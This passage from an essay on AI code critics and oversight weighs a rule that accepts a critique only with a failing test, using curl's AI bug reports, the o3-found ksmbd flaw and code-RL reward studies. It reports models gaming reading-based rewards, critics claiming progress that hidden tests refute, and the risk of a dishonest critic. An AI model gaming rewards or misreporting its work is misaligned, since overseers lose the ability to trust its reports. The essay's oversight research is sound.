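| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 98% | 75% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69% | 96% | 66% | 9% |
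| Qwen-2.5-72B | 43% | 91% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 51% | 100% | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28% | 90% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

Five of the six reviewers improved on both measures, and two judged every case correctly. Model size made no consistent difference. With test results, the smallest reviewer did better than two much larger ones.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from misreading. Llama-3.1-8B rejected a patch from a separate set because, it claimed, the official tests had failed, but the line it cited showed that they had passed. A simple program can read "pass" or "fail" without this risk, so an overseer should not give that step to a small model.

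### Tests that nobody wrote in advance

Official tests come from people who already know the right solution. To find out what is possible without them, Guo and colleagues built a sequence of checks that stops at the first clear answer:

1. If the patch changes no code, reject it.
2. If an automatic check finds an error that the patch introduced, reject it.
3. Have a language model write a test from the issue and the patch. Keep the test only if it fails on the old code because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the new code, and accept or reject the patch according to the result.
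4. If there is still no answer, Llama-3.1-8B votes five times. It may decline to decide.

This sequence caught 76% of the defective patches by GPT-5.4 and 80% of those in a second set by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also rejected 66% and 67% of the good patches in the two sets, respectively. These results are poor, because a reviewer that rejected two thirds of all patches at random would catch about two thirds of the defective ones.

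The last step is mostly at fault. In the GPT-5.4 set, the sequence rejected 21 of 32 good patches, and Llama's votes caused 19 of those rejections. The published totals imply that Llama rejected about 76% of the defective patches that reached it and about 70% of the good ones, so its votes barely distinguished between them. The test-only rule would have discarded those votes.

With these tools, though, a strict test-only rule would have missed most of the defects and wrongly rejected 6% of the good patches. When a generated test failed on the new code, the patch was defective 82% of the time. Only two good patches were rejected before the last step, so 9 of the 11 rejections must have been correct. About 74 of the defective patches had changed some code, so the tests exposed roughly one in eight of them.

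A passing test isn't a reason to accept the code either. Only 30% of the patches that passed a generated test were correct. The incorrect ones usually passed because the test covered just part of what the issue required. So if a critic submits no failing test under the rule, the code may be sound, or the critic may have tested the wrong thing.

A better test writer would raise the catch rate, and AI systems have improved since. The more basic objection is that the study also used the official tests to decide which patches were defective, so its data cannot contain a defect that those tests miss. Code with a race condition that the tests never trigger would count as acceptable, and so would a patch that METR's maintainers would reject for its structure. If a reviewer objected to that structure, the study would record a false rejection. The perfect scores therefore don't show how many defects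 an overseer would miss by ignoring every critique without a failing test.

### A contest that required proof

DARPA, the research agency of the US military, used a version of the rule in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. The contestants were systems that found and repaired security flaws without human help. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", an input that made the target program crash or triggered an automatic checker for dangerous behaviour. The organisers could run the input, so a system could not score just by describing a flaw convincingly.

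The rule suited the contest because the organisers had planted most of the flaws and could choose ones that such an input would reveal. The critic also doesn't have to supply an expected value for a crash, which removes the risk of a wrong test. People who maintain real software cannot choose its flaws, and curl is the best-documented example of what they receive from AI critics.

### False and true AI reports at curl

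curl is a program and library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations according to Stenberg, in *The pressure*. Daniel Stenberg founded the project and still leads its development. From April 2019, curl paid rewards for security reports, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over US$100,000. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had described a real vulnerability. In 2025, as people began to submit whatever an AI system had told them, the share fell below 5%.

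A false report could take a long time to disprove. According to LWN, Stenberg tried several measures. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

False reports stopped being a problem for curl even though it did not adopt a test-only rule. By April 2026, almost every report involved AI, and Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15% to 16%. More of the remaining reports described ordinary bugs. When asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

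Better tools can still produce overstated reports. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes him on an AI-written report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. He has since written that the first scan by Anthropic's model Mythos found only one problem, of low severity.

The better reports created a different problem because there were so many. By mid-2026 curl was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them. He had to verify each claim and judge its importance. If the flaw was real, he also had to write a patch, work out when the flaw had entered the code and publish an explanation. Requiring a test would speed up only the verification. According to Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), the team announced that it would take no security reports from 1 July to 3 August.

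Since March 2026, Stenberg has described a policy of accepting reports through the HackerOne platform without paying for them. His list of twelve things the project wants from a reporting system includes private discussion and the power to block abusive users, but not a failing test.

curl's experience in the autumn of 2025 suggests what such a requirement might have cost. While false reports were still pouring in, a security researcher named Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible faults. He had found most of them with ZeroPath, an AI-powered code analyser, as Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, explains. A second list came from another AI tool, Aisle. The team went through all 809 entries, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, reports that about 15% were real problems, which the team fixed. That makes roughly 120 faults in code that other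 analysis tools had been checking for years. ZeroPath claims about 170, but it has a product to sell.

Nobody seems to have published how many of these faults came with a test that reproduced them, but probably few did. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] September 26, 2025*, mentions that Rogers's list arrived as five files in a standard format for static analysis results. Static analysis examines code without running it, so a strict test-only rule would have rejected such a list unless somebody first wrote the tests. The rule would also have spared the team from reviewing nearly 700 entries that led to no fix. But the team members were experts who could tell which entries needed fixing, and they evidently thought the work worthwhile, since they later ran more scans.

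Shortly before he sent the list, Rogers had reported a flaw in curl's support for logging in to file servers with Kerberos, an authentication system. He was right about the flaw, but another bug in the surrounding code kept the program from reaching it. No failing test was possible, and the team removed the feature.

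## What the rule leaves out and what could be accepted besides

The test-only rule misses every defect that no failing test can show, such as the Kerberos flaw in curl, and some that a test could have shown.

The rule catches a defect only if a failing test is possible, the critic finds the defect, and the critic writes a valid test for it. So

share of defects caught ≤ D × F × V,

where D is the share of defects that a failing test can demonstrate, F is the share of those that the critic finds, and V is the share of its finds for which it writes a valid test. The true share may be lower than the product, because an overseer can wrongly reject a valid test.

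Suppose there are 1,000 defects and D is 77%, the share of severe failures in five distributed systems that a unit test could reproduce. This value is generous, since some of those tests force the order of events. Suppose also that F is 80% and V is 70%, which are both invented. Tests can then demonstrate 770 of the defects. The critic finds 616 of these and writes valid tests for 431. The other 569 defects stay in the code, including all 230 that no test can demonstrate, so the undemonstrable share rises from 23% of the original defects to about 40% of those that remain.

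| D | F | V | Caught | Left in the code | Undemonstrable share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 80% | 70% | 431 | 569 | 40% |
| 77% | 90% | 90% | 624 | 376 | 61% |
| 77% | 100% | 100% | 770 | 230 | 100% |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 112 | 888 | 90% |

The last row uses a value of D closer to the one for problems that human reviewers raise. A better critic leaves fewer defects, but a larger share of them are the kind the rule can never catch.

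If the critic in the first row is as good at finding undemonstrable defects as demonstrable ones, it finds 184 of them. The rule rejects these, along with 185 correct critiques for which the critic could not write a valid test. Better test writing could recover the 185, but accepting the others would require a wider rule.

### What a model learns from a critic that needs tests

Suppose a developer uses the critic to train the model that writes the code. Each proven defect lowers the model's reward, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that earn higher rewards. If two programs pass every test but only one contains a race condition, both get the same reward, so training doesn't steer the model away from writing the race condition.

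*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the training of Xiaomi's coding models. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Training then weights each attempt by its score minus the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. A small, careful repair that passes gets the same +0.75 as one that also rewrites unrelated code.

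Their remedy is to have an AI grader rank the passing attempts and shift credit towards the better ones. With their settings, the four passing attempts might get credit of 1.02, 0.92, 0.86 and 0.20, so even the worst gets some for passing.

The argument shows that test-based training doesn't discourage undemonstrable faults, but not that it makes them more common. They might become more common if sloppy code is an easier way to pass the tests, or rarer if a model that learns to avoid wrong results also learns to be careful in general. Only measurements can settle this, but studies so far mostly compare training on tests alone with training on tests and quality together.

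In Xiaomi's experiment, Claude Opus 5 rated two models' attempts at 30 tasks without being told which model wrote which. The model trained with tests alone averaged 3.70 out of 5, with 25.4% of its attempts in the top quality tier. The model trained with the quality ranking averaged 4.03, with 34.3% in the top tier. I would not rely heavily on these numbers, because no human rated the code and Opus used the same five criteria that the second model had been trained to meet. The tests-only run also had other problems, since its pass rate on one benchmark fell from 58.5% to 50.2% over its last eight steps.

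*Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) trained small models with and without a reward from an automatic quality checker. Human judges who did not know which model had written which code preferred the quality-trained code in 78.6% of 159 pairs. In a printed example, the quality-trained code includes type hints and avoids an unused import, which are fairly small improvements. For the smallest of the three models, the share of tests passed fell from 30.5% to 21.7%.

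Both studies show that a quality reward improves the code. Neither shows that training on tests alone makes the code worse than it was before, and there is weak evidence against that claim. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, ran thirteen current models on the same benchmarks and found that more capable models write more maintainable and secure code, but not more efficient code. The evidence is weak because developers may have rewarded quality in training those models. Leading AI agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a security benchmark.

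Perhaps the most useful experiment is in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026), because one of the rewards it tests is close to the test-only rule. The paper's system, FALCON, attacks a program and records what happens. In training, it lowers the security reward only if a fixed rule finds a violation in the record of a run. The experiment compared this reward with one from a static analyser and one from a model trained to score code by reading it. Every version also rewarded passing the functional tests.

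| Security reward | Programs that worked and were secure (7-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|
| Model that reads the code | 54.5% |
| Static analyser | 57.1% |
| Analyser and reading model together | 56.9% |
| Violations seen in runs (FALCON) | 68.7% |
| FALCON and analyser together | 70.9% |
| FALCON and reading model together | 77.3% |

In the rule's favor, the reward based on runs beat both rewards based on reading. In a smaller model, the two reading-based rewards kept rising while the share of working, secure programs fell, so the model was learning to raise its score without writing better programs. But the reading model's unproven judgments added 8.6 points when FALCON's evidence accompanied them. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a January 2026 survey, similarly recommends relying mainly on running the tests when training models to fix reported issues, and using other signals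 as supplements.

All these scores come from tests of the finished programs, though, so we can't tell from the experiment what happened to faults that no test could show.

The tests that developers use for training also have faults. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public training benchmarks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Other tests reject correct solutions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) mentions tests whose expected output contains a typo, so a model must reproduce the typo to earn its reward. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a system that trains one agent to repair code with feedback from tests. A fully correct repair usually earns at least ten times the reward of one that fails the chosen test. When the researchers tried AI-written tests in training, a correct repair that failed a wrong test earned the same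 low reward as a bad one.

### A kernel flaw that o3 found by reading

In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan reported a serious flaw in Linux that OpenAI's model o3 had found without running any code. The flaw, CVE-2025-37899, is in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files with other computers over a network. Heelan, in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, explains that it depends on two connections that share one login session:

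1. One part of the server starts handling a request on the second connection. The request needs the session's user record.
2. The first connection logs off. The server waits for that connection's own requests to finish, but not for those on the second connection.
3. The server frees the memory that holds the user record.
4. The request on the second connection reads the record, which is no longer there.

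Depending on the timing, the kernel may crash or an attacker may be able to corrupt its memory. A test that uses one connection at a time will never reveal the flaw, and a test that uses two at once will usually miss the short interval when the flaw has an effect.

Heelan had been testing o3 on a related flaw he had found himself. He ran it 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw. It found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no bug in 66, and made 28 false reports. (His figures add up to 102.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

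He then gave o3 about 12,000 lines. It found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, but one of the other reports described the new flaw. He estimated the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50.

Heelan confirmed the report by reading it against the code, and his post does not describe a test that triggers the flaw. He was well placed to judge the report because he had already used shared sessions to reach an earlier flaw in ksmbd. The kernel's developers fixed the reported flaw, and *CVE-2025-37899*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), links to three of their changes.

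Heelan also learned from the report that his repair for the first flaw was inadequate. He had proposed clearing the pointer to the user record immediately after freeing it, but a second connection could still read the record between those two steps. A test of the first flaw that used only one connection might well have passed with his repair in place. When he reread o3's earlier reports, he found that some contained the same mistake and others avoided it.

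Under the test-only rule, an overseer would have discarded the report. A harness that paused the request on the second connection until the server had freed the record could probably have proved it, but somebody would have had to build one. Without it, an overseer who cannot read kernel code could not have told this report from the false ones. Models have improved much since o3, as curl's experience shows, so the ratio would probably be better today.

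### Four wider rules

An overseer who wants to keep reports like this one could relax the rule in several ways. The table assumes that the strict rule admits Robodebt once everyone agrees on the law.

| What the overseer accepts | Which of the seven cases get in | Who bears the cost of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A failing test only | Robodebt | The overseer, who checks the expected value |
| Any executable check | Robodebt, both kinds of race, the lease manager, KyberSlash and Debian's keys | The overseer, plus an expert who checks that the harness is fair |
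| Tool reports and proofs | Both kinds of race, KyberSlash, and simple structural faults such as duplicated code | The programmers who go through the warnings |
| Anything that an expert confirms within a fixed budget | All seven, if the expert knows the subject and gets to the critique | Whoever pays the expert, up to the budget |
| Unproven claims from a critic with a good record | Possibly all seven | The programmers who change correct code, and its users |

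### Accepting any executable check

This change brings in the most cases for the least extra trust, but the critic should not decide alone what counts as a failure. Besides their training experiment, Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini repair its own programs for five rounds on 119 security tasks, with one of four kinds of feedback. They measured the improvement twice, once by the feedback's own verdicts and once with tests that neither the model nor the critic could see:

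| Feedback | Gain by its own verdicts | Gain on the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Violations seen in recorded runs (FALCON) | 33.3 points | 25.2 points |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 5.0 points | 6.7 points |
| An AI judge that reads the code | 16.0 points | none |
| Tests with expected results chosen by the critic | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The last row is what the test-only rule becomes if nobody checks the expected values. The critic kept reporting progress, but the programs got no better. (The drop of 1.7 points is only two tasks, so it could easily be chance.)

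FALCON avoids this by having one model write the attack without saying what should happen, and judging the record of the run in a separate step. The system also discards an attack unless the record shows that the program under test caused the suspicious effect. In a trial on larger projects, its checks rejected 11.4% of the attacks. An overseer could ask for the same evidence before trusting a critic's harness.

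Judging the record of a run is also easier than judging source code. GPT-5.2 was right in 88% of cases when given the record but in only 61% when given the code, and from the code it judged half of the secure cases insecure. Twenty-one fixed detectors and a check for crashes were right in 97.5% of cases without using a language model. This is encouraging for an overseer who cannot read code, because an expert can examine such detectors once.

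FALCON evaluates one run at a time, so it would miss KyberSlash and Debian's repeated keys. The argument for accepting checks that compare runs or force a schedule is based on individual examples, such as the attack that recovered a Kyber key.

### Accepting tool reports and proofs

The value of this rule depends almost entirely on which tools the overseer accepts. A race detector like the one Uber used applies a definition of a race and seldom raises a false alarm. Tools that look for suspicious patterns are much less dependable. On the same 119 tasks, CodeQL caught 34% of the insecure cases and wrongly flagged 18% of the secure ones.

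A critic can also reduce a tool's warnings without improving the code. Using the same number of model calls for each, Kadam compared repeatedly revising code in response to an analyser's warnings with writing several versions and keeping the best. The revised code got fewer warnings, but an AI judge rated it lower for every model. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies and found that only 70 had measured any aspect of quality besides the one targeted for improvement, so similar losses could have gone unnoticed in most of the published successes.

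Some evidence favours static tools. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained a model called DiffuCoder with different rewards. The model solved 67.1% of the HumanEval problems when the reward came from a static checker, compared with 53.9% when it came from passing tests. The difference was less than a point on two other benchmarks, and a second model benefited less. The researchers think the checker helps most when a model passes too few tests to learn much from them.

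Machine-checked proofs produce fewer false alarms than any of these tools, provided someone other than the critic has approved the statement they prove. The overseer should also set the list of accepted tools in advance, because a critic that can choose among fifty analysers will usually find one that flags the code.

### Sending unproven critiques to an expert

Accepting critiques on an expert's judgment is the only rule that can reliably admit a maintainability defect, and it is how both the ksmbd flaw and the curl faults were fixed. The difficulty is the number of critiques to read. In the first illustration, the test-only rule discarded 369 correct critiques. If 15% of unproven critiques are correct, as with the curl lists, those 369 would be among 2,460. An expert who needs 20 minutes for each would take 820 hours to read them all. In 200 hours, the expert could read 600 and would find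 about 90 real defects.

A fixed budget of review time limits how much of it false alarms can waste, but it also leaves some critiques unread. The overseer should therefore read critiques in order of how much harm the claimed defect could do, rather than how confident the critic sounds. Jarmak likewise treats human attention as scarce and sends work to people according to risk. Experts also get more done if less demanding checks come first and settle what they can.

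The overseer can also adjust the critic to the expert time available. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write many critiques of the same code and picked one by its predicted quality plus a bonus for each problem it raised. A larger bonus gives the expert more claims to check, so an overseer with less expert time could set a smaller one.

The expert also has to know the right subject, which for Robodebt was welfare law rather than programming.

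### Weighting a critique by the critic's record

If a critic has made many claims with tests and most were right, an overseer might also believe some of its claims without tests. If a share p of the claims without tests are right, acting on one makes sense when missing a real defect would be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold is 0.25 at p = 80% and 4 at p = 20%.

Nobody seems to have tried this rule on code, and a critic's record on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. In Heelan's benchmark, 8 of o3's 36 reports were right, which gives a threshold of 3.5 false alarms. When he gave the same model more code from the same part of Linux, he estimated one right report to 50 false alarms, which gives a threshold of about 50. A record of finding wrong results may be an even poorer guide to a critic's judgement of timing leaks or code structure. If the critic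 is dishonest, its record on claims that people check is no guide to the claims that nobody checks.

As part of the remedy, the overseer could spend some of the expert's budget checking critiques drawn at random from those without tests, and keep a separate record of the critic's accuracy for each kind of defect. If a critic is right about 80% of the time, estimating its accuracy to within ten percentage points takes around 62 checks. Five kinds of defect would need 310 checks, or about half of the 200-hour budget, and a new version of the critic would need a new record.

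Until someone shows that critics' records carry over, it is safer to use them only to decide which critiques the expert reads first. A misleading record would then waste some of the expert's time, but it would not lead a programmer to change working code.
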